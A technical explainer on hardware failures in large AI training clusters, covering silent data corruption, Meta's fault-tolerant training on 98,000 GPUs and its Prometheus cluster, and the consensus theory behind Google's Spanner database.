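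They agree more closely that rare errors do little harm, and most defective chips make errors rarely. Google's median defective accelerator gave one wrong output per 1,090 hours, or about one per 200,000 steps at 20 seconds a step. A hundred such chips in one job would together cause an error about every 2,000 steps. That is below the lowest rate tested in either Berlin or *LLM-PRISM*, one step in 1,000, which had no measurable effect on the loss. A typical defective chip therefore probably does no harm to the loss, and most of the danger comes from the few that fail often. Among ByteDance's defective GPUs, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from one in 100 million to all of them.

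Some of the injected errors were also more extreme than natural ones. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, exponent bits flipped less often than the other bits, and half of the wrong values were zeros. *TrainSDC* flips four random bits in each 16-bit value, which changes at least one exponent bit 96% of the time. The Berlin researchers chose exponent bits because the others had no effect, and they didn't test blocks of zeros. *LLM-PRISM* uses the most realistic error patterns, which come from the design of an actual GPU, but it gives extra weight to single-bit flips, which Tung and colleagues found to be a minority of errors.

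Permanent defects seem to matter more than transient errors, such as those from cosmic rays. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident they detected on the GPU where it first occurred, after anywhere from seconds to days. One GPU passed all its tests after a reboot but produced errors again a month later. Recomputing a step on a defective chip will often give the right answer, but the chip still has to be removed.

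How these results apply to the largest models is less clear. The biggest model in the controlled experiments had about 5.4 billion weights, while Meta's job with 37 interruptions trained a model with 2 trillion. A larger job has more replicas to dilute an error but also more defective chips, and Pei and colleagues found that a larger model can trigger faults that a smaller one doesn't. They trained on one server at a time, so their results don't show how much thousands of healthy machines would dilute an error.

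### Changes that the loss doesn't show

Monitoring the loss is an unreliable way to detect corruption. When Zheng and colleagues injected errors into training, this method caught only 16% of them, after an average of 127 steps. A harder question is whether an error can change a model's behavior while its loss stays normal.

There is some evidence that corruption can harm a model even when its loss looks nearly normal. *LLM-PRISM* tested models whose loss had stayed near normal or recovered, and found lower accuracy on a test of reading children's books and a test of working out what pronouns refer to. In *TrainSDC*, faults that corrupted ten values at a time raised the final loss of the 1-billion-weight model by only 0.017, but the model's first choice for the next token differed from the fault-free model's at about 6% of positions. With protection, the figure was 0.9%.

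A model with different weights or word choices isn't necessarily worse. Rounding differences alone can give two fault-free runs different weights, and in *LLM-PRISM* perplexity varied by up to 1% between fault-free runs. A fall in test accuracy is evidence of damage only if it is larger than the variation between fault-free runs.

Both studies also used small models trained only to predict text, so they couldn't test whether corruption changes how a finished assistant follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or pursues a goal over a long task. Every instance made from the affected weights would share any such change, so comparing instances with one another wouldn't reveal it.

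Researchers could test whether silent data corruption changes how a finished model behaves by training a large model several times from one checkpoint, with and without a faulty server, and comparing the results. They would need several runs without the faulty server to measure normal variation, and at the size of Meta's model each run would occupy thousands of GPUs.

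## Meta's clusters of 100,000 GPUs and more

Numerical errors caused only a small share of the interruptions to Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults of all kinds interrupted it nearly 700 times, yet it spent 95% to 97% of its time on training. After each failure, every GPU restarted from the last checkpoint, as in Llama 3's training run.

Salpekar and colleagues argue that this method becomes too wasteful somewhere between 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs. They report that on 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. A company that tripled its cluster from 32,000 GPUs to 100,000 would get only about 40% more training. Repeating work lost in a failure, which Daly's formula includes, would lower the 44% slightly.

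### Where the ten minutes go

Finding a replacement for the broken GPU takes up part of the restart time. If the job returns all its machines to Meta's scheduler and requests a new set, the wait can reach five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby eliminates most of that wait.

Opening connections is harder to speed up. Before GPUs can train together, they must exchange addresses and set aside memory for the data they will send one another. This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so six times as many GPUs needed 12 times as long. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes Meta's communication software, the causes are operations that must run one after another, network congestion and the amount of computation. One change to that software removed a staggered wait that had taken 100 seconds at this scale.

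ByteDance had a similar problem on much smaller clusters. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that connecting 2,048 GPUs took 1,047 seconds, partly because every process waited for all the others each time a group of GPUs had connected. ByteDance cut the time to under 5 seconds, and to under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs. Better software can therefore save a lot of time, but Meta still needed 200 seconds after customising its own.

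The first training step after a restart is also slow because the software has to load several batches of data and compile parts of the program. On 98,000 GPUs, this step took about 200 seconds instead of the usual 20. The remaining work, such as starting the training program, checking the machines and loading the checkpoint, takes about the same time on a cluster of any size.

This breakdown is approximate because some stages vary a lot from one restart to the next, and Salpekar and colleagues didn't have the resources to repeat the measurements at full scale. But restarts clearly become slower as a cluster grows, when they would need to become faster to make up for more frequent failures. If connection time kept growing at the same pace, a million GPUs would need more than an hour to reconnect.

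### How training continues without the failed replica

When a part breaks, Meta's fault-tolerant hybrid sharded data parallelism (FT-HSDP) restarts only the data-parallel replica that contains it. Each replica occupies thousands of GPUs.

Salpekar and colleagues use 10 to 20 replicas. With more replicas, each failure would remove a smaller share of the cluster. But every replica has to hold the whole model and the optimiser's running averages, so with fewer GPUs per replica, each GPU would have to store more. Meta moves some of this data to the servers' ordinary memory, and a GPU can fetch a gigabyte of it back in about 60 milliseconds.

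A step works as follows:

1. Each replica reports the number of its next step to a consensus service, a small group of machines that keeps an agreed record even if some of them fail. The replicas with the highest number count as healthy.
2. The healthy replicas train on their own data. Each GPU then exchanges gradients with the GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other replicas.
3. If a GPU fails during the exchange, the others notice after waiting 60 seconds. They drop its replica and set up the exchange again without it.
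4. Within each surviving replica, one GPU acts as leader and asks all the others whether they finished the exchange. If they all did, the replica updates its weights. If any did not, the whole replica discards its gradients and repeats the step.
5. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets replacement GPUs and restarts, which takes about ten minutes. The other replicas continue training.
6. When the failed replica is ready, it reports its old step number and finds that it is behind. It copies the current weights and running averages from a healthy replica, and for that step it sends a gradient of zero.

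The vote in step 4 is necessary because a GPU can fail partway through an exchange. Suppose replica 0 fails during step 99, after it has finished exchanging gradients with replica 1 but not with replicas 2 and 3. Replica 1 can update its weights and go on to step 100, while the other two have to repeat step 99. Without the vote, each GPU would decide for itself, and one replica could end up with some weights from before the update and some from after it, which would make its calculations meaningless.

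Replicas can still reach different decisions. In the example, the consensus service shows that replica 1 is ahead, so replicas 2 and 3 copy its weights and send zeros for one step. The system therefore settles disagreements in favor of the replica that is furthest ahead.

An example shows why a zero gradient works. Suppose a weight is 0.500 after step 99. In step 100, three healthy replicas compute gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for it, and the returning replica sends 0. All four receive the total, 0.6. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, each lowers the weight by 0.006 to 0.494. The returning replica did no training in this step, but it matches the others because it started from the same weight and applied the same total.

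In training, a returning replica can skip the steps it missed. It only has to copy the weights before the current step ends, which normally takes less than 20 seconds because thousands of GPUs copy their own portions at once. Most other systems that keep several copies of their data can't skip ahead like this. A database replica that has fallen behind usually has to work through every change it missed while new changes keep arriving, so the other replicas may have to slow down to let it catch up.

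NVIDIA's standard communication software couldn't support this design because it needs a fixed list of participants from the start. Earlier systems had to restart every machine to change the list, which took minutes. Meta's engineers wrote replacement software for the exchange between replicas. It uses ordinary processors to keep track of the participants and GPUs to move the data. In tests with messages of 256 megabytes to 1 gigabyte, it was at most 7% slower than NVIDIA's software and sometimes slightly faster.

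Agreeing on which replicas are healthy takes only about 0.7 seconds, partly because there are just 10 to 20 of them. An early version took 9 seconds, which would have made every step nearly 50% longer. Meta found the problem before the GPU cluster was ready by simulating a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors.

### The test on 98,000 GPUs

According to the *Hyperscaler Insights Report*, Meta emptied five working datacentres to build a cluster of 129,000 H100s. Salpekar and colleagues ran their one full-scale test on 98,304 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. The model had several trillion weights. With all 12 replicas healthy, each GPU ran as fast as it did without FT-HSDP, and it kept that speed when only 11 replicas were left.

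When the researchers killed a replica, the other 11 stalled for about three minutes. They had expected about half that: 60 seconds to notice the failure, a few seconds to reorganise and 20 seconds to repeat the step. A software bug added 45 seconds. A system that smooths out sudden changes in power use added another 45, because it started up when the stall idled 98,000 GPUs at once. When the lost replica returned, the next step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds, so the whole job lost another 100 seconds.

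The two stalls add up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds, but Salpekar and colleagues give the total as about three minutes. Their figure fits if both 45-second delays are removed. They had fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power delay, but had not yet repeated the test.

With a total stall of three minutes, a failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes to restore a replica, each cycle has 8 minutes of training with 12 replicas and 7 minutes with 11:

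(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper misprints 11/12 as 11/18, which would give 68%, but its answer of 80% is correct. With the stalls the researchers observed, the result is 72%. Both 80% and 72% are far better than 44%.

Training with a changing number of replicas could also affect the model, because each step uses less data when a replica is missing. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on only 256 GPUs, training models that use 3 billion weights per token on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest pattern they describe, they removed three replicas for 4,000 steps, twice within 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more than usual but returned to normal. By the end, neither the loss nor the results on four sets of test data differed noticeably from those of uninterrupted training.

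The fluctuations were smaller when the researchers lowered the learning rate while replicas were missing. They multiplied it by the square root of the share of replicas still working. With 11 of 12 replicas working, this cut the learning rate by about 4%.

This is reasonable evidence that losing replicas does little harm, but it comes from a job with 1/384 as many GPUs and a very different pattern of failures. On 100,000 GPUs, a replica would drop out about every 54 steps and return about 30 steps later, throughout months of training. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the small test's result may not hold at full scale, but they point out that almost no company can afford repeated experiments at that scale and that developers routinely choose training settings in small runs.

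### Prometheus

Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus, is in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, linked by fibre and "functioning as a single machine". At full size it will have roughly a million GPUs, "all functioning in lockstep". Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that in October 2026 the cluster had the computing power of 536,000 H100s, spread over weatherproof tents, rented sites and ordinary datacentre buildings. The number of physical GPUs is lower, because the newer chips are faster than H100s.

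Techstrong IT reports that the network layer Meta developed to join neighbouring datacentres carries 16 to 48 petabits a second per pair. Some of the GPUs in Prometheus can each send 800 gigabits a second, so 20,000 of them at full speed would fill a 16-petabit link. A cluster with hundreds of thousands of GPUs therefore has to keep most of its traffic inside buildings.

"Single machine" fairly describes how the GPUs cooperate on a training job, but the parts don't all have to work at once. *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, relays Meta's account of its reliability work, as reported by The Register. Meta trains several copies of a model at once. A fault affects only the copy in which it occurs, while the others repeat the step and continue. FT-HSDP uses the same principle.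 The copies share one state and together perform one computation, which can continue after losing a copy.

Meta used the first phase of Prometheus to train its Muse Wonder models. Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% in pre-training, the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text. They report goodput above 90% in reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the better attempts. They don't explain the difference. It may be because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which separate copies of the model can do without waiting for one another.

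According to ServerNews, Meta's Prometheus cluster initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. A synchronous job on 8,000 GPUs would have stopped every 86 seconds, or about every four steps at 20 seconds a step. Over the following year, Meta cut the rate by 99%, to about 11 a day.

A major cause was the new rack design. It connects GPUs in groups of 72 with very fast links, whereas Meta's H100 systems connected only eight. Prometheus has more than 600,000 of these links, and even a slight loss of signal quality makes a link stop and recover repeatedly. Meta began monitoring the links continuously and stress-testing them to find weak ones before a rack enters service.

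### Eight spare GPUs in every rack

Meta trains on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each group and keeps the other eight ready to take over when one fails. Reflection AI uses the same proportion for its Beam model but gives its spare nodes less urgent work, while the spares in Prometheus sit idle, according to ServerNews. At that proportion, a cluster of a million GPUs would have 111,000 spares, more than the total number of GPUs in the FT-HSDP test.

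In *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026), Meta's engineers explain the choice. They model a cluster of 1,024 racks with 72 GPUs each, or 73,728 in total. A rack holds 36 trays of two GPUs. Each tray fails once in 20,000 hours on average, the rack's shared parts fail once in 10,000 hours, and a repair takes a day. The failure rate for one rack is therefore

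36/20,000 + 1/10,000 = 0.0019 per hour

which is one failure every 22 days. With one-day repairs, about 45 of the 1,024 racks have something broken at any moment.

If the job needs all 72 GPUs in a rack, one broken tray makes the other 70 useless to it, and Meta would have to keep 8.6% of its racks in reserve. With eight spare GPUs in each rack, most failures don't take the rack out of service, and Meta would need only 1.4% of its racks in reserve.

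Using spares inside racks as well as reserve racks leaves about 12% of the cluster's GPUs idle, compared with 8.6% for reserve racks alone. But the active GPUs in a rack can run 3.4% faster by using power that the idle ones leave unused. Overall, Quirk and colleagues calculate that the cluster does about 2% more useful work.

Meta also considered treating each rack as four smaller blocks of 18 GPUs. This requires fewer reserves because a failure disables a smaller block, but the model trains about 15% more slowly because more communication has to use slower links. Meta therefore uses larger groups and accepts that one fault can disable more GPUs.

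*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) proposes using the healthy GPUs in a damaged rack instead of replacing the whole rack. Tensor parallelism normally divides each layer equally among GPUs, but this method divides it unevenly among the GPUs that still work in a damaged rack. In one calculated example, a job with eight racks per replica needs 90 spare racks to avoid pauses if it drops every replica that has a fault, but only 16 with uneven division. A version that also gives the remaining GPUs more power needs no spares and loses less than 1% of its speed.

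Goodput figures also depend on how spare GPUs are counted. In the plan by Quirk and colleagues, 68.5% of all GPU time goes into training, compared with the 85% that Meta reports for Prometheus. Quirk and colleagues count idle spares as lost time. They also assume that a failure occurs every 35 minutes among the roughly 65,000 working GPUs, and that each failure loses about nine minutes: one to detect it, six to restart and two to repeat lost work.

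The Prometheus figures almost certainly leave out the spares. If 8 of every 72 GPUs were always idle and counted as lost, goodput could not exceed 64/72, or 89%, yet Meta reports more than 90% for reinforcement learning. Counting the spares would lower 85% to about 76% and 90% to 80%. These figures are closer to the share of paid-for machine time that Meta used.

### How often each cluster stops

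Dividing total GPU-hours by the number of interruptions makes clusters of different sizes comparable. The last column shows how often a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop at each rate.

| Job | GPU-hours per interruption | What Meta counted | Interval on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | Unexpected interruptions | 30 minutes |
| Later job, about 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | Unexpected interruptions | 50 minutes |
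| FT-HSDP study, 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | Failures | 18 minutes |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder runs | 47,000 | Overall interruptions | 28 minutes |
| Prometheus, after further fixes | 54,000 | Overall interruptions | 32 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, so the figure for the 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server. The 30,000 figure is less certain because they call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. If 100,000 GPUs had failed at the same rate as the 32,000, failures would have come every 50 minutes. A large new cluster with more links between buildings could well be less reliable per GPU, but nearly three times the failure rate is a large difference.

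The definitions don't match exactly either. Llama 3's figure leaves out 47 planned stops, and would fall to 45,600 if it included them. If "overall" means that the Prometheus figures include planned stops, 45,600 is the fairer comparison. If the Prometheus figures also count the hours of idle spares, the rates for working GPUs are about 42,000 and 48,000. These adjustments are small, so Prometheus is probably about as reliable per GPU as the cluster that trained Llama 3.

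The daily figures that ServerNews reports for Prometheus are harder to reconcile. Eleven interruptions a day for 8,000 GPUs is one per 17,500 GPU-hours, about a third of the interval Meta gives elsewhere. Meta's targets do roughly agree with each other, since two interruptions a day for 8,000 GPUs is one per 96,000 GPU-hours and the other target is one per 100,000. So the figure of 11 probably comes from an earlier period or covers more kinds of event. ServerNews describes an interruption as almost any fault that forces a job to stop and return to a checkpoint, whether or not a GPU has failed.

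### Better parts or faster recovery

A job loses less time if its parts fail less often or if each failure wastes less time. Both changes probably reduced the time lost between Llama 3 and the later 32,000-GPU job. Llama 3 lost less than 17 minutes per stop. The later job stopped every 2.6 hours and lost 3% to 5% of its time to these stops, or about 5 to 8 minutes per stop.

The 17 minutes for Llama 3 is an upper limit. If we use that figure, a job on 32,000 GPUs with the old failure rate and the old recovery time would have lost about 18% of its time. The better failure rate alone would have reduced this to 11%, and faster recovery alone to between 5% and 8%, so recovery appears to be the larger improvement. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Llama 3 lost about 5% of its time, which is 8 or 9 minutes per stop, and in that case most of the gain came from fewer failures.

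The comparison at 100,000 GPUs is clearer because the recovery times come from the same study. The table gives the share of time spent on training, calculated with the three-minute stall for FT-HSDP.

| | Failure every 18 minutes | Failure every 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every GPU restarts | 44% | 80% |
| Only the failed replica restarts | 80% | 93% |

Changing the recovery method helps about as much as making the hardware nearly three times as reliable. Meta can also control its recovery software more easily than the reliability of its GPUs, which it buys from NVIDIA. Combining the two improvements would bring a job on 100,000 GPUs close to the efficiency Meta had at 32,000.

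In Prometheus's first year, by contrast, the fall in interruptions must have come mainly from fixing links, firmware and other faults. Spare GPUs let a job restart sooner after a GPU fails, but they don't prevent the interruption. Lee and colleagues also credit firmware fixes, among other changes, for the rise from 47,000 to 54,000 GPU-hours.

Such fixes can take weeks to reach a whole cluster. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that took 15 days. After six days, the automatic system halted the update because too many servers in one zone had failed to reboot cleanly. Those servers had been stuck for hours before the update arrived. Vashishtha's team changed the safety check to ignore servers that were already unhealthy, and finished the update nine days later.

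Over the longer period from Llama 3 to Prometheus, the number of GPU-hours between interruptions hardly changed. The newer cluster still does more work between interruptions, despite its more complicated racks, because each new GPU does more than twice as much arithmetic per hour as an H100. But each generation of hardware also brings new faults. In the 32,000-GPU job, connections to drives and other devices were the second-largest cause of interruptions, at 18%, although they had been negligible before. One firmware bug prevented drives from storing any new data.

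### A million GPUs in lockstep

At 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a job on a million GPUs would stop about every 3 minutes 15 seconds. FT-HSDP, as Meta tested it, would be of little use, because each failure would stall the whole job for about three minutes. Even if Meta reached its target of 100,000 GPU-hours, the job would still be interrupted every six minutes.

The loss of whole replicas is easier to handle. If each replica had 8,192 GPUs, as in the test, a million GPUs would form about 122 replicas. With ten-minute repairs and a failure every 3 minutes 15 seconds, about three would be missing at any time, or 2.5% of the cluster. But Meta designed its gradient exchange for up to 16 participants. Replicas pass data around a ring, and the number of transfers grows with the number of replicas, so 122 would need a different arrangement.

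The time that healthy replicas spend waiting for a failed one is a bigger obstacle. The 60-second timeout alone would take up nearly a third of each interval. Salpekar and colleagues plan to replace it with their tool for finding faulty servers, which collects data every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses it in under 5. If the replicas then needed 5 seconds to reorganise and 20 to repeat the step, each failure would still hold them up for 35 to 50 seconds, or about a fifth to a quarter of each interval, even if replicas could rejoin instantly.

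Distance adds much less delay. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta plans to spread AI work over regions hundreds of kilometres apart. A ring of 12 replicas needs 22 rounds of transfers for each exchange. If every round crossed 500 km of fibre, this would add about 55 milliseconds per exchange, while a step takes 20 seconds. A job makes many exchanges per step, but most can overlap with computation. Link capacity could still be a problem, because every replica has to send and receive gradients for the whole model.

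*SPARe* (2026) proposes another way to avoid stalls and tests it in simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs. It assigns each portion of a step's training data to several groups of machines. If one group fails, another can supply the missing gradients, so the job needs to return to a checkpoint only when every group with a particular portion has failed. No two portions share more than one group, which limits the damage from any single failure. The method reduces restarts of the whole job without more reliable hardware, but it requires extra computation, and the copies of each portion have to be in different failure domains, such as separate racks.

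## Spanner: a database that keeps one state across continents

Meta's replicas can discard and repeat a training step interrupted by a failure, because no one outside the job relies on it. But a database of bank balances or advertising accounts has to keep every change it has confirmed, even if a whole site burns down, and show users everywhere the same version. Google built the Spanner database to do this over long distances. Bacon's *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* reports that by 2022 Spanner answered more than a billion queries a second and held several exabytes (millions of terabytes) of data.

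### How Spanner records a change

*Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2013) describes a database that divides its data into many portions and keeps replicas of each at several sites, typically three to five. The replicas of one portion form a group with a leader. Every change goes through the leader, which uses a consensus procedure called Paxos to make the replicas record the same changes in the same order. The group has decided on a change once a majority of its replicas have logged it.

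A majority is enough because any two majorities of the same group share at least one replica. Suppose a group has *n* replicas and up to *f* of them may crash. The leader can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replicas to respond, because the rest may never do so. Two sets of *n* − *f* replicas have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. To be sure of finding every earlier decision, a new leader needs that overlap to include at least one replica:

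*n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1

Three replicas can therefore survive one crash, and five can survive two. A fourth replica adds no protection, because a majority of four is three. A replica that never worked counts as one of the failures. Google's engineers once started a group of five with one replica's name misspelled. The group seemed to run normally, but it could survive only one more failure.

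Different groups have different leaders, so no single machine sees every change in order. Spanner orders changes by timestamp, but clocks at different sites never match exactly. Google's TrueTime service therefore gives the time as an interval that should always contain the true time. It relies on GPS receivers and atomic clocks, which tend to fail for different reasons, and each server checks its clock against them every 30 seconds. Between checks, TrueTime allows for a drift of 200 microseconds a second, or 6 milliseconds over the 30 seconds. Message delay adds about 1 millisecond, so the possible error in either direction grows from 1 to 7 milliseconds between checks and averages 4.

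Suppose the interval runs from 100 to 108 milliseconds past the second. The leader gives the change a timestamp of 108, the latest possible time, and waits to confirm it until the earliest possible time has passed 108. Any change that begins after the confirmation, even on another continent, will get a later timestamp. This "commit wait" takes about 8 milliseconds, but it overlaps with other work. In a test with one replica, it added only 4 milliseconds to each write.

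### One write at three sites

Suppose a bank keeps an account balance at sites A, B and C, with the leader at A. A message's round trip takes 20 milliseconds between A and B, and 70 milliseconds between A and C. The balance is 500 and a customer withdraws 100.

1. The bank's software reads the balance at A, which locks the record against other changes. The software calculates the new balance, 400, and sends it to A.
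2. A gives the change a timestamp, logs it and sends it to B and C.
3. B logs the change and replies. After 20 milliseconds, A knows that two of the three replicas have it, so the change is final.
4. The commit wait is already over, so A confirms the withdrawal and releases the lock.
5. C's reply arrives after 70 milliseconds, when A no longer needs it.

C may still hold the old balance when A confirms the withdrawal. To avoid returning an old balance as the current one, each replica tracks the time up to which its data is complete, and a request for data from a later time has to wait. A program that can use slightly old data can ask for the balance as it was ten seconds ago, and usually gets it from the nearest replica without waiting.

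Suppose one site fails. If it is C, the customer notices no difference, because A and B are still a majority. If B fails, A has to wait for C, and the withdrawal takes 70 milliseconds instead of 20. If A fails, B and C need a new leader, but they can't elect one until the ten-second lease they granted A runs out. A confirmed withdrawal survives because B or C has logged it. If A failed before either received the change, the withdrawal is lost, but the customer never got a confirmation.

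Corbett and colleagues tested this by killing every server at one of five sites while clients made 50,000 reads a second. Killing a site without leaders had no effect. When they killed the site that held all the leaders, reads almost stopped, then recovered over about ten seconds as the leases ran out. When the leaders had time to hand over leadership first, the read rate fell by 3% to 4%.

Services built from many parts can recover less smoothly. In October 2026, Google lost contact with a zone in London. Google Cloud (2026) reports that traffic began moving to neighbouring zones automatically, but new jobs stalled because requests to components in the lost zone had to time out.

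A network split is different because all three sites still work. If A loses its links to B and C, it can log a withdrawal but can't get a second vote, so it never confirms the withdrawal. After A's lease runs out, B and C elect a leader and serve the customers who can reach them. Customers who can reach only A can read old balances but can't withdraw money. When the links return, A copies the changes it missed. If the split separated all three sites, none could confirm anything.

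### The CAP theorem

The bank could instead let both sides of the split continue, but then a customer with 500 in the account could withdraw 400 at A and another 400 at B. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no system can avoid this choice. Gilbert and Lynch proved the conjecture in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. It is now known as the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A partition is a network split.

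Their definitions are strict. A system is consistent if every operation appears to happen at a single instant, as if one machine handled the operations one at a time. It is available if every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. During a split, the network may lose any number of messages.

In the proof, the machines are split into two groups and all messages between the groups are lost. One client writes a new value to the first group, which has to confirm it. Another client then reads from the second group, which also has to respond. The second group hasn't received the write, so it returns the old value. The system has answered both requests, but it isn't consistent.

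The theorem applies only when messages go missing. Gilbert and Lynch show that machines with timers and a known limit on message delay can give consistent answers whenever the network delivers every message, and risk outdated answers only when some are lost. The majority side of a split can also continue without contradicting the theorem. Under the theorem's definition, a system is unavailable if even one working machine never responds, but customers can accept a small amount of downtime.

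Spanner's designers gave up availability during a network split, whereas web caches stay available by returning old pages when they can't get new ones. Google made splits rare by running Spanner on its private network, where each datacentre typically has at least three independent fibre connections. In figures from 2017, network problems accounted for 7.6% of Spanner's incidents and had caused no large outage. Users' own errors, such as overload, accounted for 52.5%. The two biggest outages came from software bugs that hit every replica of a database at once, and a majority vote among replicas can't prevent that kind of failure.

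### Why no procedure can guarantee a decision

Even if the network eventually delivers every message, a replica waiting for a reply can't tell whether the other machine is dead or slow. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if even one machine may crash, no procedure can guarantee that the others will ever agree on a choice between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that machines make no random choices, have no clocks, may wait any length of time for a message, and can't detect whether another machine has crashed.

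The proof has two steps:

- At least one starting position leaves the outcome open. Suppose instead that every starting position fixed the outcome. If we change the machines' initial values one at a time, we must at some point move from a position that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1. These two positions differ in only one machine's value. If that machine crashes at once, the others can't tell the positions apart, so they must reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.
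- From any open position, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, in a way that keeps the outcome open. An unlucky order of delivery can therefore postpone the decision forever, even if every message arrives and no machine actually crashes.

In Paxos, for example, two replicas that both try to lead can keep interrupting each other's proposals.

The result means that a system can't be guaranteed to reach a decision, but it can still reach one nearly all the time. Fischer and colleagues suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or procedures that decide with probability 1. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) developed the timing approach. Its procedures never let two correct machines disagree, however late the messages are, and they reach a decision once messages start to arrive within some time limit. Paxos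 also prevents such disagreement, and Spanner's long leases make contests between leaders rare.

Late messages can therefore stall Spanner but can't make its replicas record different decisions. A clock that drifted faster than TrueTime allows could also put changes in the wrong order. Corbett and colleagues considered this unlikely because bad processors were six times as common as bad clocks in Google's records.

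### Delays and availability in practice

Spanner's first customer was F1, Google's advertising database, which had three replicas on the east coast of the United States and two on the west. Corbett and colleagues recorded its operations over 24 hours:

| Operation | Mean delay | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 8.7 ms | 21.5 billion |
| Write to one group of replicas | 72.3 ms | 31.2 million |
| Write to several groups | 103.0 ms | 32.1 million |

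These figures are more than a decade old, but faster computers can't shorten the time a signal takes to travel between coasts. When all the replicas were within a millisecond of each other, a write took 14.1 milliseconds with one replica and 15.4 with five, so agreement between replicas adds little delay over short distances. Distance and waiting for locked records probably explain most of F1's longer delays.

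At 72.3 milliseconds per write, a record can change about 14 times a second if each change depends on the last. F1 as a whole made more than 700 changes a second, because groups can handle unrelated changes at the same time. A change that involves many groups takes longer, since all of them have to take part. In a test, the average time rose from 14.6 milliseconds for one group to 122.5 milliseconds for 200.

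Google aims to keep Spanner available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. When Meta tested training on 98,000 GPUs, a single failure stalled the job for about three minutes. The difference comes partly from how many machines each system needs working at once. Suppose each of three sites is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. A system that needs all three would be down for about 26 hours a year, while one that needs any two would be down for about 95 seconds.

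### Replicas that send conflicting values

Paxos can handle crashes but not Byzantine faults. The name comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who then compare what they received. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

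Three generals can't manage this if one is a traitor. Consider what Lieutenant 1 sees in two cases:

| | Loyal commander, Lieutenant 2 a traitor | Traitorous commander, both lieutenants loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Order from the commander | Attack | Attack |
| Lieutenant 2's report of the order | Retreat (a lie) | Retreat (the truth) |
| What Lieutenant 1 must do | Attack | The same as Lieutenant 2 |

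Lieutenant 1 has to attack in the first case and can't tell it apart from the second, so Lieutenant 1 must also attack in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to follow the commander's order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things in the second case.

A fourth general solves the problem. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two correct copies of the order and one false one, so a majority vote gives the right answer. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants exchange the orders they received. Each then has the same three orders, so they all make the same choice.

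A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement despite *f* traitors. If 3*f* were enough, three generals could each simulate *f* members. One traitor among the three would then control only *f* members, so the generals could reach agreement despite the traitor, which has just been shown to be impossible.

The system needs the same minimum number of replicas when messages may be late, because any two voting groups must share at least one correct replica. Two groups of *n* − *f* replicas share at least *n* − 2*f*, but up to *f* of those may be faulty. The overlap must therefore be at least *f* + 1, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

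Signatures that no one can forge help only under some conditions. Lamport and colleagues show that signed orders allow loyal generals to agree despite any number of traitors, provided that they can detect a missing message. Dwork and colleagues found that this advantage disappears when the limits on message delay are unknown or sometimes fail. Their results give the smallest group that can survive *f* faults:

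| Type of fault | Known time limits that always hold | Time limits unknown or sometimes broken | No time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any number of faults allowed | 2*f* + 1 | No guarantee |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Any number of faults allowed | 3*f* + 1 | No guarantee |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | No guarantee |

### Agreement on a wrong value

In the bank example, one machine calculates the new balance. If its processor gives 410 instead of 400, Spanner will copy 410 to all three sites, and the replicas will agree. Byzantine agreement wouldn't correct the error either, because it makes every correct participant accept the same value without checking the arithmetic. A signature would only confirm which machine sent the 410. To catch the error, several machines would have to calculate the balance separately and compare their results.

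Replication is more useful when a value is corrupted in one replica after the replicas have agreed on it. Google compares the full contents of Spanner's replicas, by default once a week. If one replica differs from the majority, an operator destroys it and Spanner rebuilds it from the others. But an error can persist for up to a week, and the comparison can miss it if a newer value has already replaced the corrupted one.

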